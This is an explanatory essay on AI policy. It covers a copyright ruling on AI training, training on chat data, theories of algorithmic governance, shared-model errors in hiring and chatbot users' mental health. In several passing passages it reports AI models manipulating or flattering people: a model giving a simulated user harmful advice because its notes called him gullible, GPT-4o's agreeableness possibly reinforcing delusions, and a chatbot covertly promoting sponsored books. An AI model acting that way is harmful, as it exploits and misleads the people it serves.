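An appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time on 29 September 2026, in a case about a search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the start-up Ross had built a competitor to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers, basing many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The court held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use.

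*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use of a model hardly changed the purpose. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million court opinions that it was free to use, but it chose the headnotes because they were quicker. The court held that ease does not justify copying. Anthropic and Meta also chose pirated books largely for convenience.

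Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, takes it as a bad sign for chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises it as a disservice to fair use.

The ruling is probably narrow. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool didn't generate text, the headnotes weren't very creative, and Ross competed directly with the company it copied. The ruling most clearly raises the price of data for a developer whose product would replace the source. As of 5 November, US courts had not settled the general question of whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams (2026)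 in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

### Training on users' conversations

A company with a popular chatbot can collect data from its users that nobody else can crawl. Their requests show what people want, and their ratings and corrections show where the model fails. OpenAI got millions of comparisons between replies from its users each day, and Meta used conversations from Instagram and WhatsApp for its AI characters.

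Default settings determine much of what a company collects. By 2025, OpenAI trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic had generally not trained on consumers' chats, but it changed its terms in August 2025. It asked users to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already on, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who left it on.

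Neither company trained on business customers' conversations by default, whether these came through office subscriptions or through the programming interfaces that other firms use to build products. A law firm won't buy a chatbot that might learn its clients' secrets, and it spends enough to demand an exemption. A single consumer lacks that bargaining power, even with a paid subscription.

The exemption changes whom the data represent. In an invented example, 400 of every 1,000 conversations come from business accounts and 600 from consumers. Contracts are the subject of 100 of the business conversations and 20 of the consumer ones. They therefore account for 12% of all conversations, but only 3.3% of the consumer conversations the company can train on. The sample over-represents private life relative to professional work, and it also misses people who care enough about privacy to change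 the setting.

Business customers use AI laboratories' models for accounting and legal work every day, but their contracts keep that work out of training. This is probably one reason why the laboratories pay accountants and lawyers to design practice tasks for the models.

A laboratory without revenue would also want such conversations, but it rarely has enough users. Ai2 helped collect about a million of them for a public dataset, WildChat, by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. Getting these data depends more on having a popular product than on wanting a profit, although companies can usually afford to run one and non-profits can't.

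### Does licensing pay creators or protect large firms?

The argument for licensing is that people will write less if AI models trained on their work draw away their readers. Chhabria thought AI companies could afford to pay, and he called the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology "ridiculous". Meta forecast that generative AI would bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

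But a price that Meta can afford may exclude almost everyone else. Ai2's main training run for Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, which would pay for about 900 books at $3,000 each. Courts could spare non-profits, though not commercial start-ups, by treating academic copying more leniently than commercial copying, and Chhabria suggested that the difference might matter a great deal.

Owners can also refuse to license their data. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* summarises Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross got the headnotes through a contractor after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence. Thomson Reuters had meanwhile used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. A group of newer competitors, Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), filed a brief in support of Ross, which had already closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit. Even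 without a licence, Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, but that would have taken longer.

Whether licensing pays creators depends mostly on who owns the rights. HarperCollins's offer and the Anthropic settlement paid authors, while Reddit's contracts paid the company rather than the users who wrote the posts. The concern that licensing favours large firms is strongest for big collections with a single owner, because only a few developers can afford them and the owner may be a competitor. Free copying wouldn't give developers equal access to data either, because the largest would still have their users' conversations, which they have little reason to sell.

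## In what sense do firms rule people through their models?

AI companies choose the objectives and data behind models that can affect which applicants an employer interviews, which products a shopper hears about and how an office worker words a letter. Several scholars describe this as a kind of rule, using the word in a broad sense that comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, for whom governing included any effort to guide how people behave. A government can also rule by issuing orders and punishing people who disobey, but AI companies give the public few orders, and closing an account is about the worst punishment they can impose.

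These scholars object to different things. Most of them were writing about software that scores or ranks people, before chatbots became common, and an objection to a credit score may not apply to a chatbot.

### Governing through profiles

Rouvroy and Berns (2013) introduced the idea of "algorithmic governmentality" in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (translated as *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*). They use the term for the automatic collection and analysis of huge amounts of data to model, anticipate and influence what people might do.

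They divide the process into three stages. Companies and governments first store data by default, often before anyone knows what it will be for. Software then looks for correlations without a hypothesis to test. Finally, an organisation matches each person to a profile built from those correlations and acts on the profile, often by changing the person's surroundings instead of telling them what to do.

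Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days and finds one for 180 euros. She checks other sites, finds nothing cheaper, and comes back half an hour later to find that the price is now 230 euros. The airline's software has profiled her as a "captive traveller", because her searches and her departure date suggest that she needs the ticket. From another computer she would see 180 euros again. The increase works as an alarm that makes her buy before she has thought about it. The prices are hypothetical, and Rouvroy and Berns say only that some travel sites were reportedly adjusting prices this way.

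Sellers have always charged desperate customers more, but in this account the difference now is that nobody tells the traveller she has been judged desperate, so she has no chance to deny it. In a talk that appeared as Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), *The Digital Regime of Truth*, Rouvroy said of people governed in this way that "we no longer appeal to your capacity of the understanding and will". She and Berns argue that organisations can now get what they want from people without addressing them as people who might answer back. They don't claim that people have lost their capacity for understanding and will, or that such systems arise without human intentions.

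Mistakes also do less to discredit the system. If software wrongly flags someone as a fraudster, the organisation can use the case as data to refine the profile. An agency that wants to catch every real fraudster or terrorist may accept any number of false alarms without regarding them as failures.

Profiles can influence officials as well as the people they describe. Rouvroy gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a prisoner will reoffend. The law leaves the judge free to ignore it, but a judge who releases a prisoner despite a prediction that they will reoffend will be blamed personally if the prisoner commits another crime. The safest course for the judge is therefore to follow the prediction.

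### Regulation and lost participation

The legal scholar Karen Yeung offers a narrower concept, algorithmic regulation, that is easier to apply. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) restate it as the sustained and intentional use of algorithmic decisions to influence behaviour or manage risk. Such a system needs a standard, a way of monitoring people against it, and a way of acting on the result. Yeung distinguishes two forms of each, which gives eight types of system. The standard may be fixed or adaptive, the monitoring may use past conduct or predictions, and the system may act automatically or advise a person.

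Henry Farrell's article *AI as Governance*, reprinted in *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (2026), describes how Amazon used AI to hire and fire self-employed delivery drivers. Its reasons sometimes looked arbitrary to people, and an engineer told Bloomberg that executives had expected the system to go wrong. Yeung's types help to show what protection a driver would need. If software dismisses drivers automatically for late deliveries, a driver needs a way to correct the record. If it predicts who will be late and advises a manager, the driver needs a way to challenge the prediction before the manager acts on it.

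In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) is more concerned with what citizens lose when such systems work well. Prices structure what people do in a market, and laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy. Danaher calls a system in which algorithms do this an "algocracy". He focuses on the problem that people may be unable to understand a decision even when nobody is hiding anything, and sets aside the familiar complaint that organisations collect data secretly.

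When software picks taxpayers for an audit, an official may have to request each selection, may only supervise a system that runs by itself, or may play no part at all. But even an official with the final say can hardly second-guess a selection that depends on a pattern too complex to put into words.

Danaher starts from a puzzle about government by experts. Suppose some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and a procedure is legitimate because it produces good outcomes. If one group is better at finding those outcomes, it seems to follow that this group should decide. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place. Each gain in accuracy becomes a reason to hand over another decision, and citizens gradually lose the ability to understand how the state treats them or to contribute to its decisions. He thinks legitimacy depends on participation as well as results,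 so greater accuracy isn't enough to make a procedure legitimate. He is pessimistic about the remedies, because resisting the algorithms would mean giving up their benefits, and it is hard to involve people meaningfully in decisions they can't follow.

Danaher's argument is about decisions that the state can enforce, so it applies to a company most directly when a public body uses the company's model. A shopping site that ranks products in a way nobody understands does not raise the same problem.

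### Profit and the right to govern

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff explains firms' attempts to steer people mainly by the pursuit of profit. In her account, Google discovered that it could use records of people's searches for more than improving its search engine. With the surplus data, it could predict which advertisements people would click and sell the benefit of those predictions to advertisers. Other companies followed. Firms then had a reason to steer people as well as watch them, she argues, because the most reliable way to predict behaviour is to cause it.

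Her best-known example is *Pokémon Go*, a game in which players walk around real streets looking for imaginary creatures. Businesses such as shops and restaurants paid the game's developer to make their premises places that players would want to visit, so the developer was selling visits by people who were playing for fun.

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks what could justify power of this kind. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he observes that many of our dealings with each other now pass through software, and that whoever controls the software can shape them. He calls this "intermediary power". An online marketplace, for instance, can make buyers less likely to deal with a seller by putting that seller on the tenth page of results, where few people look.

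Lazar says we should ask what power is for, how its holder uses it, and whether that holder is entitled to use it. Good answers to the first two questions don't guarantee a good answer to the third. A platform might remove abusive posts for good reasons and give everyone a fair appeal, but its users could still ask why this company should decide what counts as abuse.

### Do these accounts fit language models?

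People can argue with a chatbot but not with an airline's pricing software, which weakens the comparison with Rouvroy and Berns's traveller. A user who thinks a chatbot has misjudged her can say so, and the chatbot may well change its answer. But her reply usually affects only that conversation, and it doesn't affect the rewards unless the company later trains on it.

A chatbot can also act on a profile that its user never sees. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model gave a simulated man harmful advice because its notes described him as gullible, and he had no chance to dispute the description.

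Danaher's worry about incomprehensible decisions may still apply to language models, even though they will explain any decision in plain words. A model generates the explanation as it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe what actually produced the decision. A plausible explanation could even leave an official worse off than no explanation, because the official would have less reason to investigate.

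Yeung's concept needs more adjustment to fit a general model. It covers systems designed for what Ulbricht and Yeung call a "pre-specified regulatory purpose", and a general model has no such purpose when pretraining begins. According to *Brief book review* (2021), *Algorithmic Regulation*, which Yeung edited with Martin Lodge, adds that these systems continually generate knowledge from the activity they regulate. A language model's parameters, by contrast, normally stay fixed between versions. The concept fits better once somebody puts the model to use. An employer that uses it to screen applicants is regulating access to jobs, and a developer that trains it to refuse certain requests is enforcing a rule on every user.

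Zuboff's account fits companies that use people's chats to choose advertisements, as Meta and OpenAI do. It fits a coding subscription poorly, because the customer pays for the code the model writes and nobody buys predictions about the customer.

### Models built for tasks nobody has named yet

Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024), in *A world model*, argue that critics need a new account for generative AI. A traditional scoring system learns the relation between an input and a label. For a hiring screen, it might estimate

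p(shortlist | résumé)

from past résumés that people have marked as successful or unsuccessful. A language model instead estimates the probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ:

p(x₁, ..., xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × ... × p(xₙ | x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁)

Training a model to predict the next token needs no labels, because the text already contains that token. But a label is also text, so a customer can paste in a résumé, ask whether to interview the applicant, and have the model continue with "yes" or "no". The same model can then draft the rejection letter, even if the developer never thought of either task.

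In zero-shot use, a model attempts a task from a description alone, with no examples. Amoore and colleagues see a "zero shot politics" in this, the promise that an organisation can respond to any situation, including one that nobody foresaw. An organisation that believes the promise has less reason to consult specialists or gather local data. One of their examples is a British government trial in which a language model drafted answers to parliamentary questions. If ministers used such models when deciding whether to close a hospital, the models would influence which possibilities they considered.

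They illustrate this with a promotional video by Palantir, an American company that sells software to armies and governments. A military operator asks a language model for three ways to target enemy equipment. The model suggests aircraft, long-range artillery or a small team on the ground. Amoore and colleagues ask what a model would have to learn before it suggested calming the situation or checking the evidence again. But the operator had asked for ways to attack, so the request had already narrowed the options. A better test would be to ask the model an open question about what to do.

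Amoore and colleagues' point about hidden information has firmer support. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by an unfinished sentence about Marie Curie. The model supplied "Polish", inferring from the examples that the subject was nationality. If a government agency removes people's nationality from its data, a model may therefore still be able to infer it from the rest. Amoore and colleagues worry about this in asylum cases, because in 2023 the British Home Office invited developers to look for ways to use AI on its backlog and its thousands of hours of recorded interviews. They acknowledge that they can't observe what a model would do with such interviews, so their concern is a reason to test the systems but doesn't show how the systems treated anyone.

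Critics of older systems often proposed correcting the labels or removing a biased column from the data. Amoore and colleagues doubt these fixes will work on a model that can produce outputs nobody can trace to a particular item in its training data.

They pay less attention to post-training, where companies do have particular uses in mind, such as coding and office work. General models also make responsibility harder to assign, because the developer can say it never designed the model to screen job applicants, and the employer can say it never trained the model.

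### Simplifying society

Farrell compares large models with much older institutions. In his account, a system of governance takes in more information than anyone could handle and reduces it to a simpler form that people can use to coordinate. The idea builds on his work with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans.

| System | What it summarises | What people act on |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Knowledge about how to produce things | Prices |
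| Bureaucracy | Facts about a society | Official categories |
| Democracy | Citizens' beliefs and wishes | Votes, opinion surveys and other forms of representation |
| Large model | Writing and images that people have made | Generated text and images |

Each system loses information. A shopper can't tell from a loaf's two-euro price whether the wheat harvest failed or the baker's rent went up, but can still decide whether to buy it. Farrell thinks modern societies couldn't function without such simplifications. A language model makes a vast body of writing usable in a similar way, by letting people question it, combine parts of it and rewrite it in another style.

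Amoore and colleagues reject the idea that a model is merely a blurred copy of its sources, but their view is compatible with Farrell's, because a summary can leave out much of its material and still produce combinations that no source contained. Farrell's comparison draws attention to the people whose circumstances the summary omits, while Amoore and colleagues are more concerned with what the model adds.

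A trained model usually serves some people worse than others. Training rewards good average performance, so developers may accept a change that helps in common cases and does harm in rare ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adjustment cuts a model's error rate by one percentage point in 95% of cases and raises it by ten points in the other 5%, which involve people in unusual circumstances. The average error rate still falls by 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points.

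Human officials sometimes handle such people better. Farrell cites work by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observe that an official faced with a strange case can rethink what a category means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence. Farrell adds that ordinary bureaucracies have also treated people monstrously at times, and that hardly anyone has systematically compared them with algorithms, so nobody knows how often officials do better.

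Simplifications also benefit some people at the expense of others. William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), a history of Chicago, describes how nineteenth-century grain traders sorted wheat into a few standard grades. This let buyers trade wheat they had never seen. It also let the owners of grain elevators, the large warehouses where farmers sold their crops, mix good wheat with poorer wheat until the blend barely qualified for the better grade. The owners kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble challenging a system that looked purely technical.

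Farrell uses his comparison to find questions, and admits that it doesn't yield testable hypotheses. The comparison also leaves out an important difference between a large model and a competitive market. One company decides what its model will reward, whereas no single seller sets the price of wheat.

### The argument from unaccountable power

An argument that companies hold power in need of justification doesn't require all of this theory. It can run as follows:

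1. A firm sets the objective for which it trains its model.
2. The model's outputs shape the options of many people.
3. Those people cannot readily leave or object.
4. Anyone who shapes many people's options under those conditions holds power that needs justification.
5. The firm therefore holds power that needs justification.

The fourth premise is moral, and most people would accept it for the only employer in a remote town, even one that never threatened anybody. The conclusion is modest, because it leaves open whether the firm has a good justification. The second and third premises are factual, and they hold much better for some products than for others.

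A hiring screen meets these conditions most fully. Amazon reportedly trained one on the résumés of successful applicants. It learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon abandoned it. Amazon chose the objective, trained the model and offered the jobs. Choosing the objective wasn't purely technical, because a screen generally can't satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once, so somebody has to decide which to give up.

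The screen directly affected applicants' options, since it could keep them from getting an interview. They hadn't chosen it, might not have known it existed, and could hardly object to a rule nobody had told them about. They could apply to other companies, which limits the power of one employer's screen. That power grows if many employers rely on the same model, because an applicant could then meet the same error at each of them.

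An employer today might instead write its own instructions for a general model to sort applicants. The first premise is then only partly true of the developer, which trained the model but didn't write the hiring criteria. The two companies share the power, and both may owe the applicants a justification.

With a search assistant, the answer depends on whose options we consider. A user who asks for a good local plumber can switch to another assistant or an ordinary search engine, which seems to weaken the third premise, but people rarely leave over an omission they haven't noticed. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a persuasive chatbot greatly increased the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and few could tell which books it had been promoting.

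The plumbers have much less choice than the user. They can't stop customers from using the assistant, and a plumber it never mentions may lose work without learning why. Lazar's idea of intermediary power describes their position well. The argument is therefore stronger for the people a search assistant describes or leaves out than for its users.

A writing aid is the hardest case for the argument. Writers can delete any suggestion they dislike. A firm with 100 million users could still have a large effect on how people write. If each user wrote one email and the firm's suggestions altered one in a hundred, a million emails would change. But a small influence on each of many people isn't the same as power over any of them, and most of these writers could easily stop using the tool.

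The argument is somewhat stronger when an employer requires staff to use the aid, or when the text affects someone else. Farrell notes that language models have tended to give characters with typically Black names stereotyped roles in the stories they generate. The writer can correct this, but the people the stereotype harms aren't there to object.

### Objections and replies

When a model controls access to something people need, it makes little difference to them that nobody has given them an order. A rejected applicant loses the chance of a job without having to obey anything. Critics can object that influence is not command, since nobody has to take a chatbot's advice and companies have no police. This is a good reason to use the word "rule" carefully and not to judge companies by every standard we apply to states. Danaher's demand for legitimacy, for example, starts from the state's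 ability to enforce its decisions.

Another objection is that users choose these tools and can stop using them. This is largely true of someone who pays for a writing aid. Users also have some influence without leaving. For example, complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering update within days. But job applicants and plumbers did not choose the models that affect them. Even users can choose only among the products on offer, and companies rarely disclose enough about the rewards they use in training for anyone to choose between objectives. Rouvroy and Berns make a similar point about profiling, which goes ahead as though people had agreed to it. They call this adherence by default, which they distinguish from agreement or consent.

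One objection is that it would be unfair to condemn models for relying on simplified pictures of people's lives, since states and markets do the same. Farrell's comparison supports this objection, and some of the scholars he cites go further, arguing that algorithms may be more accountable than officials because goals and trade-offs are more explicit in an objective function than in a bureaucratic guideline. An official who dislikes an applicant can hide that motive, perhaps even from himself. With a written objective, critics would at least have something definite to dispute.

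That advantage is lost when a company keeps its rewards and their weights secret, as most developers do, because outsiders then can't examine the trade-off. The argument above is also about whether the people affected can correct a simplification, not about simplification itself. Citizens can try to vote out a government or appeal against an official's decision, although many fail. An applicant turned down by a private company's model often has no comparable procedure. A company that offered one would partly meet the demand for justification.

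In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a long review of Zuboff's book, Evgeny Morozov argues that she mistakes ordinary capitalism for a new kind. Companies have always looked for cheap inputs and for advantages over their rivals. They will collect data if it gives them an advantage, and do something else if that pays better. Saying that surveillance capitalists watch people because surveillance capitalism requires it explains very little.

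The history of chatbots mostly supports Morozov. OpenAI was tracking its users' return visits before it sold any advertising, and it went back to relying on their approval when Google threatened its position. Competition for customers explains both without any special theory of surveillance. Farrell is skeptical for a different reason. He thinks popular writing on surveillance capitalism exaggerates how well the technology works, and he cites unpublished research by E. Yang, which found that China's surveillance systems predict political trouble poorly without other sources of data, because citizens hide the opinions the government most wants to know.

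Neither criticism defeats the argument from unaccountable power. An employer's hiring screen can affect people's lives even if the technology is crude, and an old form of power may need justification as much as a new one. The argument doesn't depend on profit either, since a charity that trained a widely used hiring screen would have the same power over applicants. Commerce matters because it influences which objective the owner picks and gives the owner a reason to keep it secret. Ai2 has published its training methods, so critics can at least find out what it rewards.

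## Who bears the costs when one general system serves every purpose?

The software that ranked hospital patients served one purpose, so researchers could compare its scores with the patients' illnesses and find the fault. Companies now sell a single model to students, recruiters, programmers and people seeking companionship. Such a model is a domain-general predictive system, meaning that people use it for many unrelated purposes, most of which its developer never specified. Generality makes the model cheap, because one training run serves everybody, but it also makes harm harder to foresee and trace. The same mistake can affect many organisations at once. Some of these harms are externalities, which fall on people outside the transaction between the company and its customer.

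### Testing a tool with no fixed job

A developer can test a single-purpose tool on its one task, but the developer of a general model has to guess what people will do with it, and their habits change. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI figures showing that practical advice now makes up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests, writing 21% and help with code 4.6%, which leaves nearly half for everything else. Tests weighted by use in July 2024 would have given writing about a third of the weight, but it now makes up only about a fifth of requests.

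Broad tests can also miss faults in particular uses, even when a product has only one purpose. Pymetrics screened job applicants for employers by scoring how they played short online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses Pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the product passed. But when each position was checked separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, who sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions.

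Pymetrics at least had a list of positions to check. The developer of a general model usually has no list of the employers who use it for hiring, and each employer sees only its own applicants.

### Who answers for a harm?

When a general model harms someone, its developer, the firm that deployed it and the employee who used it can each argue that another is responsible. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found engineers reasoning this way before ChatGPT existed. They interviewed 27 people who built AI systems at companies, at universities and in open-source projects.

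They describe a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. It may begin as academic research, become a free pretrained model, and reach the plant through a contractor who adapts it to the cameras there. Engineers at each stage of such chains tended to place responsibility elsewhere in the chain. A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models could not think of a particular misuse that would worry him. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from other people's components knew that translations can be biased, but thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers was relieved that colleagues dealt with those customers for him.

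Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest. This speeds up the work but leaves no engineer responsible for the effects of the whole system. Many of the engineers recognised the harms but sincerely believed that dealing with them was someone else's job. The study is based on 27 interviews, so it can't show how common this belief is.

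The firm at the end of the chain may not know the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers may not know that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when components from different suppliers work together. Commercial secrecy explains the first, but the other two would arise even among non-profit suppliers. Academics and open-source volunteers also passed responsibility along, so the division of labour seems to matter at least as much as profit. People who are harmed then face what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each organisation can plausibly blame another.

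### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all three. The employers may make their mistakes independently, or they may all use one model that gives each applicant the same result at all three.

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by each employer | 100 | 100 |
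| Rejected by all three | 1 | 100 |
| Rejected by none | 729 | 900 |

The chance that all three employers wrongly reject the same person is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent and 10% if they share a model. Both cases produce 300 wrongful rejections, so an employer that audits its own decisions would see no difference.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenisation, and measure it as

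H = share of people who fail everywhere / product of the separate failure rates

H is 1 when the errors are independent and 100 in the example with a shared model. The team found that systems trained on the same data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. The results for systems built on one shared general model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer gave more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the whole model. An employer who only writes instructions for a chatbot changes none of its parameters, which may make outcomes even more homogeneous, but the team did not test that.

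A shared model also lets more people get past every employer, 900 in the example instead of 729. Some economists argue that applicants can benefit on average, because people with several offers can choose the job they like best and firms still fill about as many posts. If so, a shared model mainly concentrates rejection on a few people.

Employers can also lose by sharing a model, even when it is better than their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring the highest-ranked candidate left on their list. In an invented example, Ann is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 5 and Cal nothing. A good ranking puts them in that order, and a bad one puts Ann last. Each firm's own recruiter produces a bad ranking 20% of the time, independently of the other's. A shared algorithm does so only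 6% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows one firm's expected gain.

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 7.30 | 7.09 |
| The algorithm | 7.79 | 7.20 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each gets 7.20, although each would have got 7.30 if both had kept their recruiters. When two recruiters judge separately, one usually notices Ann if the other misses her, but when both firms use the algorithm and it misses her, neither firm hires her.

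The loss in this example is under 2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That conclusion covers only total welfare, and in this example Ann loses much more than her employers do.

The pymetrics records provide the best evidence from real hiring. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% for all ten. On average, it rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% would have failed at all four and fewer than 0.02% at all ten. This comparison is rough because rates varied between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline and also found more repeated rejection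 than chance predicts. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms.

Some of the repeated rejections may have been correct, since the records don't show who would have done the job well. The software also didn't rate the rejected people as unsuitable for every job. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each was recommended by at least 52. But an applicant would have had to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

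Pymetrics trained separate models for hiring, whereas a growing number of employers use general language models. Buying from different developers may not give employers independent judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen applicants independently at random, although some of the 20% were presumably poor matches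 for the job.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of training where this agreement arises. They gave ten open models pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, changing only the name and graduation date on one application to signal race, sex and age. All ten models rejected the same 5.6% of applicants before post-training and the same 17.3% after it. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, so they agreed more often about which candidate was weaker. But it also made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

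Bone and colleagues traced this bias to supervised fine-tuning by examining the intermediate versions of Olmo that Ai2 had published. The same stage brought the largest improvement in matching people to jobs. Ai2 is a non-profit, so profit does not explain the bias well. Commerce has more to do with how far a bias spreads, because a supplier earns more by selling the same model to many employers, and each employer saves money by not building its own.

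### Heavy and vulnerable users

A service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Among 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

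OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 0.05% of users have some condition, and software finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It will report a share of 0.07%, and more than four in ten of the people it flags won't have the condition. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, because people with the same symptoms also use search engines and telephones.

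The company chooses how its model responds to these people. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and the October version in 92%. OpenAI wrote the standard itself, and it picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Still, the improvement took about two months, which suggests that earlier versions fell short partly because the company had not made the problem a priority.

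Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such case reports can't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. But the review describes how a chatbot that agrees with a user could plausibly reinforce and elaborate the user's delusions. OpenAI's training had made GPT-4o unusually agreeable at the time.

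Commercial priorities also affected what OpenAI noticed. The company tracked return visits, and its investigators looked for fraud and foreign influence operations, but nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, she and her colleagues had debated the risks of Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology and whose users often became deeply attached to it.

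*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the month-long trial in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. They did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so the finding about heavy users is only a correlation, and they had no comparison group without a chatbot. The random assignment produced subtler results. People told to discuss personal subjects became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

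Averages may also hide the people at greatest risk. In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional exchanges.

A more recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users. One group lost access for two weeks and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. Emotional state and wider wellbeing did not change measurably.

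The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. It is still interesting because about 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had taken their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues. The benefit of stopping was greater for people who had held an account for longer, but not for those who used AI for longer each day.

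By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial of 183 people in which daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. If both results hold, the convenience of a general assistant may reduce human contact more than artificial friendship does. This would not require rewarding engagement, because even a charity's chatbot that answered questions well would save people the trouble of asking a colleague.

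### Speakers of languages with little text online

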